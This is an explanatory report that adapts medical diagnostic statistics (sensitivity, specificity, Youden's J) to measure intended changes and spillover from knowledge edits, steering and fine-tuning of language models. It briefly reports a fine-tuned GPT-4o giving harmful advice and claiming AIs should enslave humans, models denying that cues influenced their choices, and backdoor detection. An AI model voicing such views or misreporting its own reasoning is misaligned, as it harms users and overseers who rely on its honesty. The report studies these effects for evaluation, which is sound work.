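# Measuring the specificity of targeted changes to AI models with diagnostic-test statistics

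## Counting intended changes and spillover in a two-by-two table

A large language model's response to a prompt depends on billions of numerical weights that its developers set by training. Sometimes a developer wants to change one part of the model's behaviour without training it again from scratch, e.g. to update an outdated fact or make the answers shorter. Here, an *edit* is any such targeted intervention on a model's knowledge, values or behaviour. A good edit changes the responses it targets and leaves the rest unchanged, so a score for edits has to cover both.

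Diagnostic tests in medicine have a similar pair of requirements. They should come out positive in people who have a disease and negative in people who do not. For decades, medical statisticians have measured the two separately, then combined them in several ways to answer different questions. The same arithmetic works for edits, once we define what corresponds to the patient, the disease and the test result.

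### Three kinds of edit

A *knowledge edit* changes a fact stored in a model. After an election, for instance, an editor may want the model to name the new prime minister but keep all its other answers the same. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a paper on weight editing in a small model, briefly describes how ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from 2022, makes such edits. To locate the fact, ROME first injects noise into the model, then restores the intermediate states one by one to find which ones the answer depends on. It then adds a rank-one matrix, the product uvᵀ of a column vector and a row vector, to a single weight matrix in the middle layers.

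*Activation steering* modifies a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. As the model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called hidden activations, and steering adds a fixed direction to that vector. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write this as h′ = h + αn̄v, where h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the direction for the behaviour, n̄ is a factor that makes magnitudes comparable across layers, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the steering strength. They obtain v by contrasting prompts that express a behaviour with prompts that suppress it. For example, adding a direction for concision should shorten the model's answers.

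*Narrow fine-tuning* means training a model further on a small set of examples of one kind. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on a separate set of coding tasks.

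### Why success on the target is not enough

Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These answers included plainly harmful advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. Anyone who had tested only the coding tasks would have recorded the edit as successful.

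The same problem arises with methods other than fine-tuning. A success rate on the target covers only prompts whose responses should change, so it doesn't measure damage to responses that should stay the same. An edit that made the model answer every question with the new prime minister's name would score 100%.

A coarse benchmark can miss spillover from knowledge edits even when it tests beyond the edited facts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten ROME edits in sequence to Llama3-8B. The edits changed almost nothing on a benchmark that compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They then had the edited and original models write freely and asked another language model to describe the differences. They tested whether each description helped a judge model tell which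 model had written which text on held-out prompts. The edited model often drifted from the question to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and on one group of prompts it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, so the drift very probably came from the edits.

Steering will probably change more than the target behaviour because, as *Scalpel and Brush* notes, a steering vector acts in every context, not only the relevant one. Ong and colleagues add the vector at every prompt and every token position, so prompts outside the target get the same push as those inside it. Across 67 behaviours and three models, they found a statistically significant effect in 33–50% of the pairs they tested, or roughly 22–33 side effects for each behaviour they steered. Most of these were modest. The median significant effect shifted a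 judge's score by 0.20–0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with only about 0.007 for random directions. Whether a shift of that size counts as a change depends on the threshold the tester sets.

A clean result on a few chosen benchmarks also doesn't rule out spillover elsewhere. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest steering that kept the loss on protected capability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and found that steering within those limits could still degrade capabilities outside the benchmarks.

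### The table in medicine

A diagnostic study sorts people by whether they have the disease and by their test result. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, use a real example of 2,162 men. The test divides the blood level of a prostate protein by the volume of the prostate, and a result of 0.08 or above is positive. They treat the biopsy result as the truth about whether a man had clinically significant cancer.

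| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 489 | 10 | 499 |
| No cancer | 1,400 | 263 | 1,663 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive (489 of 499, or 98%). *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative (263 of 1,663, or 16%). The other 84% of that row are false positives, and this share is the *false positive rate*, which always equals one minus specificity. *Prevalence* is the share of the whole group that has the disease (499 of 2,162, or 23%). *Precision*, which doctors usually call positive predictive value, is the share of positive results that are correct (489 of 1,889, or 26%). It is calculated down a column of the table, not along a row.

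The test had a high sensitivity, 98%, but it flagged 1,889 of the 2,162 men. A man who tested positive was only slightly more likely to have cancer than a man picked at random from the study (26% against 23%). Its defect was a milder form of the one in the edit that makes a model answer everything with one name.

### The table for an edit

In tests of a model edit, prompts take the place of patients. The edit should change the model's response to each *in-scope prompt* and leave its response to each *control prompt* unchanged. The tester runs every prompt through the model before and after the edit and records whether the response changed.

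| | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope prompt | a: intended change | b: missed change |
| Control prompt | c: spillover | d: preserved response |

In the top row "changed" means changed as intended. An in-scope response that moves the opposite way is a failure of a worse kind than one that stays where it was, but in this simple table both fall under b. The medical quantities then have these counterparts:

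| In medicine | For an edit | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Intended change rate | a / (a + b) |
| False positive rate | Spillover rate | c / (c + d) |
| Specificity | Specificity | d / (c + d) |
| Prevalence | In-scope share | (a + b) / (a + b + c + d) |
| Precision | Share of all changes that were intended | a / (a + c) |

This correspondence is this report's own, not a convention of the editing literature, and it fails in one respect. An edit causes the changes that the table counts, whereas a medical test only detects a condition that is already present or absent. A blood test for prostate cancer, for example, does not change whether the man has it.

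Spillover is therefore a different kind of error from a false positive in medicine, which is a mistaken belief about a healthy person. A false positive does harm through its consequences, such as worry or a needless biopsy, and a better test can correct it. Spillover is itself the harm, because the model now answers differently, whether or not anyone has noticed. Precision also has a different use. For a patient with a positive result, it gives the probability of having the disease. The tester of an edited model has already labelled each prompt as in or out of scope, so precision only gives the share of changed responses that were meant to change.

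The rows are also assigned differently. A biopsy settles which row a patient belongs to, or at least doctors agree to treat it as settling the question. For an edit, somebody has to decide which responses ought to change, and people can dispute that decision. The formulas still apply despite these differences because they are only proportions of counts, but the results need careful interpretation.

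### Edits A and B

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, 100 in scope and 900 controls, and applies two edits, A and B, to separate copies of the same model.

| | In scope, changed | In scope, unchanged | Control, changed | Control, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 |
| Edit B | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 |

Edit A has an intended change rate of 90/100 = 0.90 and a spillover rate of 180/900 = 0.20, so its specificity is 0.80. Edit B has an intended change rate of 60/100 = 0.60 and a spillover rate of 18/900 = 0.02, so its specificity is 0.98.

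The in-scope share is 10% for both, a figure the tester set by choosing how many prompts of each sort to write. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that medical researchers likewise fix the prevalence in a study by choosing how many sick and healthy people to include, and that it is not the prevalence among the patients of interest. In ordinary use, questions about one country's prime minister would make up far less than a tenth of what people ask a model.

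Edit A makes 30 more intended changes than edit B, but also 162 more unwanted ones. Which is better depends on the purpose of the edit. If it should make a model refuse requests for help with building a weapon, B's 40 misses may be intolerable and A's needless refusals only a nuisance. If it should correct the name of a prime minister, disturbing a fifth of all other answers seems far too much damage for 30 more correct ones. *Informedness*, the intended change rate minus the spillover rate, is one way to combine the two rates into a single score, but any single score requires a weighting of intended changes against spillover, which the counts do not.

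### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

Papers on knowledge editing have their own names for these quantities. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026), which proposes a new editing method, describes three measures as the standard triad. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, *efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model's top answer to the original question is the new one. *Generalization* is the same share for paraphrases of the question. *Specificity* is the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the edit leaves the model's top answer unchanged.

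Efficacy and generalization both belong to the in-scope row of the table, and specificity to the control row. An intended change rate that pools original questions with paraphrases will fall between efficacy and generalization, which can differ widely. On CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones, Liu and colleagues report an efficacy of 99.23% and a generalization of 86.21% for the editing method AlphaEdit on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3. A tester who wrote only original questions would report a much higher rate than one who wrote only paraphrases.

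CounterFact also departs from the definitions. Its efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, which is easier than making the new object the top answer. It measures specificity with prompts that keep the relation but replace the subject with a related one. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, such a prompt might be about the location of the Louvre. The prompt counts as preserved if the model still gives the original answer (Paris) a higher probability than the edited one (Rome).

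That is not quite the share of responses that stayed the same, because a response can change a good deal without reversing the comparison, and the unedited model may already have gotten some of the comparisons wrong. AlphaEdit's specificity of 77.16% on LLaMA3 therefore does not imply a spillover rate of 23%. Calculating the spillover rate would require the unedited model's score on the same prompts, which Liu and colleagues do not list beside their results.

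Differences between methods are safer to interpret because the starting model and the benchmark are the same. On the older model GPT-J, the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ by less than two percentage points in efficacy (98.12% and 99.75%) but by more than 12 in specificity (63.74% and 76.14%).

Papers use the word "specificity" for different quantities. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) uses "Specificity" for success on the edited prompt itself, which Liu and colleagues call efficacy. It reports results on paraphrases as "Generality" and on unrelated prompts as "Locality". After edits in five domains, its method scores 0.8845 on ZsRE for "Specificity" and 0.6321 for "Locality". A reader who took the first number for the share of control prompts left alone would overstate that share by 25 percentage points. Pope and colleagues use the word for how clearly a description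 of a behavioural difference separates the edited model from the original. For figures from other sources, the formula is therefore a better guide than the label to what was measured. From here on, *specificity* has its medical sense, the share of control prompts whose responses did not change.

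## Deciding what should change and whether it did

To compute that share, a tester must first decide which prompts are controls and what counts as a change. Medical researchers use a *reference standard*, such as the biopsy in the prostate study, to sort patients. If the biopsy misses a cancer and the blood test is positive, the patient counts as a false positive and the test looks worse than it is. For an edit, the labels on the prompts are the reference standard. If a prompt that should change is labeled a control and the edit changes the response, that also counts as a false positive and the edit looks less specific than it is.

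### Where a factual edit ends

Suppose an edit gives the model a new British prime minister. The prompts that could test it fall into four groups.

| Group | Example | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who leads the British government? | In scope |
| Implied fact | Who is married to the British prime minister? | In scope |
| Similar but unrelated fact | Who is the prime minister of Canada? | Control |
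| Distant ability | What is 17 × 24? | Control |

The question about the spouse comes from *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of questions that need more than one fact to answer. Earlier benchmarks such as ZsRE and CounterFact mostly tested paraphrases and unrelated facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that these tests are not enough, because changing one fact logically changes others. They call these further changes *ripple effects*.

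One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question should then get new answers: who Carminowe's siblings are, what Prince's siblings do for a living, who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are (Prince founded it), and who the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are (Prince's full name). Two kinds should keep their old answers: whether Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling (she is) and who Prince's mother is.

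Even here, what counts as in scope is debatable. One of the rules Cohen and colleagues use to generate test questions derives a person's mother from the mother of a sibling. Under that rule, the question about Prince's mother would be in scope. Labeling it out of scope is also defensible, since the new sibling could be a half-brother with a different mother.

The groups also differ greatly in difficulty. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the edited question, and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Accuracy on questions that used another name for the subject was at least 86.8% in every setting. On logical consequences, the accuracy of ROME applied to the model GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. An intended change rate that pools paraphrases with implied facts therefore depends heavily on the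 proportion of each.

It is easy to misclassify whether an implied fact should change. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited the *MQuAKE* dataset and found an edit that makes the actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States. Another question in the dataset, listed as unedited, also depends on Haasan's citizenship. A model that has absorbed the edit will correctly change its answer to that question, but the answer key will count the new answer as an error. When Zhong and colleagues sampled 100 cases to edit, they found conflicts of this kind in 2,013 of the 3,000 cases in one version of the dataset (67%) and 1,421 of the 1,868 in another (76%). Most published results on the benchmark avoided this error only because the tests included no unedited cases, so they did not measure spillover onto those cases either.

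A few wrong labels can reverse a comparison. Edit B changed 60 of 100 in-scope prompts and 18 of 900 controls. Suppose that 12 of the 900 controls actually test implied facts, such as who the prime minister's spouse is, and that B correctly changed the answers to 10 of them. Edit B′ is identical except that it leaves all 12 answers unchanged.

| | Intended change rate | Spillover rate |
|---|---|---|
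| B, wrong labels | 60/100 = 0.60 | 18/900 = 0.020 |
| B′, wrong labels | 60/100 = 0.60 | 8/900 = 0.009 |
| B, corrected labels | 70/112 = 0.63 | 8/888 = 0.009 |
| B′, corrected labels | 60/112 = 0.54 | 8/888 = 0.009 |

B′ is the worse edit because it leaves the model pairing the new prime minister with the old one's spouse. With the wrong labels, however, it looks strictly better because it has the same intended change rate and less than half the spillover.

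A tester can then score each group separately. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a positive ripple rate, the share of implied facts that change to the right new answer, and a negative ripple rate for nearby facts that should stay the same. A nearby fact counts as disturbed if the original model got it right and the edited model does not. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged 62.5% and the negative rate 64.7%, so these methods disturbed nearby facts about as often as they correctly updated implied ones. The negative rate would probably have been lower with controls further from the edited fact.

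Some labels stay uncertain no matter how careful the tester is. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask which nationality a model should give for Obama after an edit that makes him and Trudeau compatriots. Both could be American, or both Canadian. Other edits should change the probability of a related claim without settling whether it is true. If a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. Taking a majority vote among annotators doesn't solve this, because it misrepresents them when they split into two camps.

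To address this, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right answer can be calculated. They generated sentences from Wikidata entries with planted dependencies; for example, people who went to a certain school of architecture were likely to be architects. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, they used the Bayesian model's probabilities as the labels, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from them. This is probably as close as the editing literature comes to a true reference standard, but it works only because they set the dependencies themselves. For an ordinary model, a tester can set aside the prompts whose answers the edit leaves open and report how many there were.

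### Where a value edit ends

When the target is a value, logic doesn't settle what should change, even in the easy cases. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained a steering method on 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to be honest or dishonest. Clark tested it on DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions and annotations listing the values that support or oppose each action. Clark analysed 145 items in which honesty conflicts with another value, most often self-interest (52 dilemmas), patience (27) or loyalty (18).

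In an invented case of the last kind, a friend asks you to tell her employer that she is ill when she is really at a job interview. An edit that makes a model more honest should make it refuse such requests more often, but few people would want it to put honesty above loyalty every time. The annotation shows which response is more honest and doesn't settle how far the edit should go, so the tester knows what an intended change on this prompt would look like, but not whether there ought to be one.

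The tester can show how much the results depend on the contested prompts. Suppose edits A and B were meant to make the model more honest, annotators disagreed about whether 50 of the 900 controls were in scope, and A changed 40 of those 50 towards honesty. If the 50 count as controls, A's spillover rate is 180/900, or 20.0%. If they are excluded, it is 140/850, or 16.5%. If they count as in scope, the spillover rate is again 16.5%, and the intended change rate falls from 90% to 130/150, or 86.7%. If the ranking of A and B is the same under all three treatments, the dispute about scope does not affect the comparison.

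Even controls that look safe can depend on a decision about what the target covers. Clark wrote 40 controls on topics such as correct arithmetic and favourite colours. But Clark also steered the model towards dishonesty, and a thoroughly dishonest model might well lie about arithmetic. Clark counts such lies as spillover because the target was strategic dishonesty on morally charged topics. A broader target that included compulsive lying would have put the arithmetic questions in scope.

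### Four ways to detect a change

Once the labels are fixed, the tester has to decide whether each response changed. The invented figures below are for three control prompts that call for "Yes" or "No". The answer key lists "Yes" for all three.

| P(Yes) before → after | Answer flipped | Shift in log-odds | KL divergence | Matches key after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.45 | Yes | −0.61 | 0.05 | No |
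| 0.95 → 0.60 | No | −2.54 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.30 → 0.30 | No | 0 | 0 | No |

A *flip* means the preferred answer is different after the edit. Flips are easy to interpret and can be counted directly in the two-by-two table. But whether an answer flips also depends on how close the model was to the dividing line before the edit. The first response flipped after a small shift, while the second moved much further without flipping.

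The *log-odds* of "Yes" are log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of "Yes". The shift is the log-odds after the edit minus the log-odds before. Unlike a flip, the shift measures the size of the change, and its sign gives the direction. It covers only the two answers being compared.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the original and edited models across every possible output. If the original model gives output y the probability P(y) and the edited model gives it Q(y), the divergence is the sum of P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)] over all y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It doesn't show whether a change was in the intended direction, so it suits controls, where any change is unwanted, better than in-scope prompts. To use log-odds or KL divergence in a table of counts, the tester has to choose a threshold, preferably above the chance variation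 between repeated runs of the unedited model.

The last column measures agreement with a fixed correct answer rather than change, so the third response counts as a failure even though it did not change. This method suits in-scope factual prompts, because the edit specifies the new answer. On controls, it does not distinguish errors the edit caused from errors the model already made.

### The unedited model as the standard for controls

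Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how serious that confusion is. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 control questions from ZsRE before any edit and used another language model to judge whether its replies agreed with the answer key. Only about 33% did. Of those, 0.5% strictly matched the key's wording, partly because a correct answer can take many forms ("MIT" or "Massachusetts Institute of Technology").

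Token accuracy, a more lenient score, measures how often a model predicts the next piece of the correct answer when given the pieces before it. It has the opposite fault, because after "Massachusetts" a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Token accuracy was 37.6% on questions where the model's own reply disagreed with the answer key, almost as high as the 40.6% on questions where the reply agreed.

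Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that specificity should compare the edited model with the unedited one, with no answer key. They did this with KL divergence and with the overlap between the two models' most probable next tokens at the end of the question. The choice of score matters a good deal when comparing editing methods. These are some of their results on ZsRE after 2,000 simultaneous edits:

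| | Token accuracy | Same top token as before | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.6% | 100% | 0 |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% | 0.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% | 0.92 |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% | 2.19 |

All three methods improved the model's token accuracy on questions they should not have affected, and AdaEdit was the best at preserving knowledge by this measure. But AdaEdit did the most damage of the three by both comparisons with the unedited model. A likely reason is that the 2,000 question-and-answer edits taught the model the dataset's style of answer. The measures do not always conflict, since RLEdit came last of the ten methods compared on all three measures.

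Another experiment varied the weight that MEMIT puts on preserving other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the usual specificity score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of questions with the same top token as the unedited model ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. Comparisons with the unedited model also ranked the ten methods more consistently across the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.10 for scores based on an answer key.

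Some of this agreement is expected, because the preservation weight limits how far an edit moves the model's internal activations on other text, and a measure of how far the outputs moved should follow it closely. The new measures also compare only the first token after the question. A reply that now begins with "Massachusetts" instead of "MIT" counts as changed although the meaning is the same, so MEMIT's 46.0% does not mean that 54% of its answers changed in meaning. But the case against answer keys does not depend on the new measures, because a key cannot show what an edit preserved if the unedited model's answers already differ from two-thirds of it.

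Comparing an edited model with the unedited one also allows the use of control prompts that have no correct answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, ran 5,000 such prompts through both versions of a model and measured the similarity of their final hidden states, where 100 means identical. With GPT-2 XL edited by MEMIT, the usual specificity score on ZsRE rose slightly, from 24.69 to 26.32, while the similarity fell to 67.92. However, drift in the hidden states may not appear in the model's text. Conversely, Pope and colleagues found drift in free writing that had barely appeared in the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

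### Changes in the wrong direction

On an in-scope prompt, a response can change without changing as intended. When the change targets a fact, this usually means that the model gives neither the old answer nor the new one. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 ripple-effect failures of ROME on LLaMA and found that the model kept its old answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided the question with words such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. In the simple table, all of these count as missed changes, although the response stayed the same only in the first group.

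An edit to a model's values can have the opposite of its intended effect, as when an honesty edit makes a model lie where it used to tell the truth. Clark accounts for this with *net correct*, the number of correct flips minus the number of wrong ones, with a minimum of zero. Clark argues that a method that flips 20% of answers correctly and 25% wrongly does harm, but an intended change rate of 20% makes it look mildly useful. In Clark's main result, on the small model Gemma-3-1B, 29.9% of answers to the honesty questions flipped and 1.9% flipped the wrong way. If the first figure includes the second, as its definition suggests, 28.0% flipped correctly and the net rate is 26.1%. On the control questions, 47.0% of answers flipped.

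Without the minimum of zero, the net rate equals the change in the overall share of honest answers. If 40 of 100 answers are honest at first, 30 flip towards honesty and 10 flip away, 60 are honest afterwards, a gain of 20. This is the right figure for judging whether the model has become more honest overall, but it does not show how many answers changed. An edit with 30 correct flips and no wrong ones has the same net rate as an edit with 60 correct and 30 wrong, though the second made 30 honest answers dishonest. Setting negative results to zero hides more, since a net loss of 5 and a net loss of 50 both score zero. Subtracting wrong flips from correct ones one for one also assumes that a new dishonest answer does exactly as much harm as a new honest answer does good.

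An experiment that used prompts instead of edits shows that an overall rate of change can hide a large difference between changes in the intended direction and changes against it. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models from five families a choice between two options, first with no cue, then with a short cue towards one option, such as a sentence in which the user states a preference, and then with the matching cue towards the other. On 358 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, the cues changed 14.3% of choices. The models switched to the option the cue favoured in 24.7% of cases where they had not already chosen it, and switched away from it in 3.8% of cases where they had.

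Each dilemma received cues in both directions, so the two starting points were about equally common. Roughly one flip in seven or eight went the wrong way, though some of these were probably due to chance. When Blandfort and colleagues pooled the choices for each combination of model, value and cue, they found a significant reversal in only one combination (0.2%), because correct flips outnumbered wrong ones almost everywhere. A tester who saw only the pooled shifts would have concluded that the cues almost never backfired.

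Pooled reversals do occur on other tasks, making up 17.7% of the significant effects when models chose which group of people to save and 10.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias. Asking the model does not reliably reveal them. When asked follow-up questions about trials from these two tasks, models that had moved against a cue identified it but denied that it had affected them 78% of the time.

The same design suits steering, where the tester can reverse the sign of the coefficient. Clark did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think and, for comparison, told the model to be honest or dishonest in the prompt. The log-odds of the honest choice were 0.3 with no instruction and −0.4 with either instruction, so telling the model to be honest made the honest choice less likely. With steering, the honesty scores were in the right order, at −0.2 towards dishonesty, 0.0 without steering and 0.6 towards honesty. But the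 scores on the arithmetic controls were −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, a slightly wider range than on the honesty questions.

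## Informedness, the difference between the two rates

A score for an edit like Clark's, which moved the arithmetic controls at least as far as the honesty questions, has to cover both groups. *Informedness* does this by subtracting one rate from the other. Medical statisticians know it as Youden's J and define it as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The specificity of an edit is one minus its spillover rate, so J equals the intended change rate minus the spillover rate. In terms of the counts in the two-by-two table, J = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d).

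Edit A scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and edit B scores 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, so A ranks first on J. The prostate test from Monaghan and colleagues has a J of only 0.98 − 0.84 = 0.14.

### From tornado forecasts to informed bets

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published the formula in *Science* in 1884 to score tornado forecasts. Tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster who never predicts one is right almost every day but has a J of zero. W. J. Youden proposed the same formula in the journal *Cancer* in 1950 as an index for rating diagnostic tests.

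The name "informedness" comes from the computer scientist David Powers, who had a similar complaint about language software. In *Evaluation Evaluation* (2015), he objects that developers raised their programs' scores by always choosing the most common answer, e.g. by labelling "water" a noun wherever it occurs. Both names are still in use. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) use both in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* when they choose the threshold that best separates clean models from models with a hidden backdoor.

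Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, defines informedness as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than made by chance, and explains it through betting. At fair odds, a gambler who guesses breaks even in the long run, and one who always knows the outcome wins every bet. Informedness measures where a gambler falls between the two.

The same arithmetic works for edits A and B, although Powers does not apply it to edits. Suppose a gambler cannot see which prompts are in scope and bets that a prompt is in scope whenever its response changed. This example assumes that no in-scope response changed in the wrong direction. One prompt in ten is in scope, so at fair odds of 9 to 1, a correct bet wins 9 units and a wrong one loses 1. With edit A, the gambler wins 90 × 9 = 810 units and loses 180, for a profit of 630. Someone who knew the scope of every prompt would make 100 × 9 = 900 units,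 so the gambler makes 630/900 = 0.70 of the maximum. With edit B, the profit is 540 − 18 = 522 units, or 0.58 of the maximum.

Informedness also equals the probability J in a simple model of guessing. Suppose that, with probability J, an edit changes the response if the prompt is in scope and leaves it unchanged if not. Otherwise, the edit changes the response with a fixed probability g, regardless of scope. Its intended change rate is then J + (1 − J)g and its spillover rate is (1 − J)g, which differ by exactly J. Edit A's rates fit this model with J = 0.70 and g = 2/3, as if scope determined the outcome for 70% of prompts and A changed the responses to two-thirds of the rest at random.

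But A need not work like the imagined gambler. The steering that Ong and colleagues studied adds the same vector at every prompt, so it has no step that could recognise which prompts are in scope. Its J could still be well above zero, for example if the unedited model was already close to changing its answer on the in-scope prompts. For an edit, therefore, J measures how well a change in the response indicates that the prompt was in scope, and the probability describes the gambler rather than the edit. Powers's reading applies literally to a judge model that labels responses as changed or unchanged, because the judge makes predictions.

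### Zero, negative values and the in-scope share

J runs from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 only if every in-scope response changes as intended and every control response stays the same. It is zero whenever the two rates are equal, as they are for an edit that does nothing, one that changes 30% of the responses in each group, and one that makes the model answer every question with the new prime minister's name (1 − 1 = 0).

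A negative J means that controls changed more often than in-scope prompts changed as intended. In Clark's main result, for example, J is about 0.28 − 0.47 = −0.19. In medicine, a negative J is easy to fix because doctors can swap the meanings of "positive" and "negative". This doesn't work for an edit, because relabelling the responses does not restore the controls.

Random damage can score below zero, because an in-scope response counts as changed only if it changed as intended, whereas a control counts if it changed at all. Suppose an edit scrambles 30% of all responses, and half of the scrambled in-scope responses match the intended answer by chance. J is then 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. When the edit targets a fact, almost no scrambled response would match the intended new answer, and J would be close to −0.30.

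The in-scope share does not affect J, because each rate comes from a single row of the table. If the tester had written 9,000 controls instead of 900 and edit A had disturbed the same 20% of them, unwanted changes would have risen from 180 to 1,800, but J would still be 0.70. This is useful when the share only reflects how many prompts somebody wrote. J can still change if the tester uses a different kind of control.

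*Balanced accuracy*, a common score in machine learning, is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2. It is 0.85 for edit A and 0.79 for edit B. Balanced accuracy always ranks edits in the same order as J, but it can make an edit look better than it is because an edit that does nothing scores 0.50.

### RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation

At least one benchmark already reports balanced accuracy for targeted interventions under another name. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can find the part of a model's activations that holds one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. For example, while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the experimenter replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but after the same replacement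 it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The benchmark has two component scores. *Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the new value. *Iso* (for isolation) is the share of prompts about other attributes on which it still gives the old value, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

Cause is an intended change rate and Iso is a specificity, so J = 2 × Disentangle − 1. Huang, Wu and colleagues do not make this conversion, but it follows from their formula. Strictly speaking, Iso compares answers with the correct value, not with the unedited model's answer. The difference is small here because the researchers kept entities and prompts for which Llama2-7B mostly gave the correct answer (94–97%, depending on entity type).

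These are some of their results on entities that the methods had not seen in training:

| Intervention | Disentangle | J |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | −0.03 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 0.13 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 0.20 |

DAS learns which directions in the activations to replace by training on examples of the desired change. Multi-task DAS also trains on examples of what should stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would score close to 50%, so the methods in the first two rows did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The best method scored 60.1%, with an intended change rate only 20 percentage points above its spillover rate.

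A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted RAVEL to compare such autoencoders on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and selected features differently. Its reference intervention, an estimate of the best achievable result, scored 0.87, which corresponds to a J of 0.74.

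Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this version five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. Cause averaged 0.676 and isolation 0.736, so J was 0.41. The standard deviation was 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation, but only 0.001 for their average. If the errors had been independent, the average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013, so they must have nearly cancelled. This was probably because a seed that produced a stronger intervention raised the intended change rate and the spillover rate by similar amounts. J can therefore be very stable across seeds even when the edits differ.

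*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) has the same form as J but measures something else. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced it, and SAEBench includes it. The tester trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, for each of several related classes, e.g. dentists and attorneys in a set of short biographies. The tester then sets to zero the autoencoder features that matter most for one class and measures how much accuracy each probe loses:

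TPP = drop in the target probe's accuracy − mean drop in the other probes' accuracy.

SAEBench prints the formula with the accuracies in the opposite order, which would give a successful removal a negative score. But its text describes high scores as good, and *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which follows the same protocol, writes the formula using drops in accuracy, as this report does.

TPP differs from J because it uses drops in accuracy rather than shares of changed answers. If 30% of a probe's answers turn wrong and 10% turn right, its accuracy falls by 20 points, although 40% of its answers changed. TPP also has a lower maximum. Even a perfect removal would score around 0.5, because a probe that has lost all its information still gets about half of a balanced test right.

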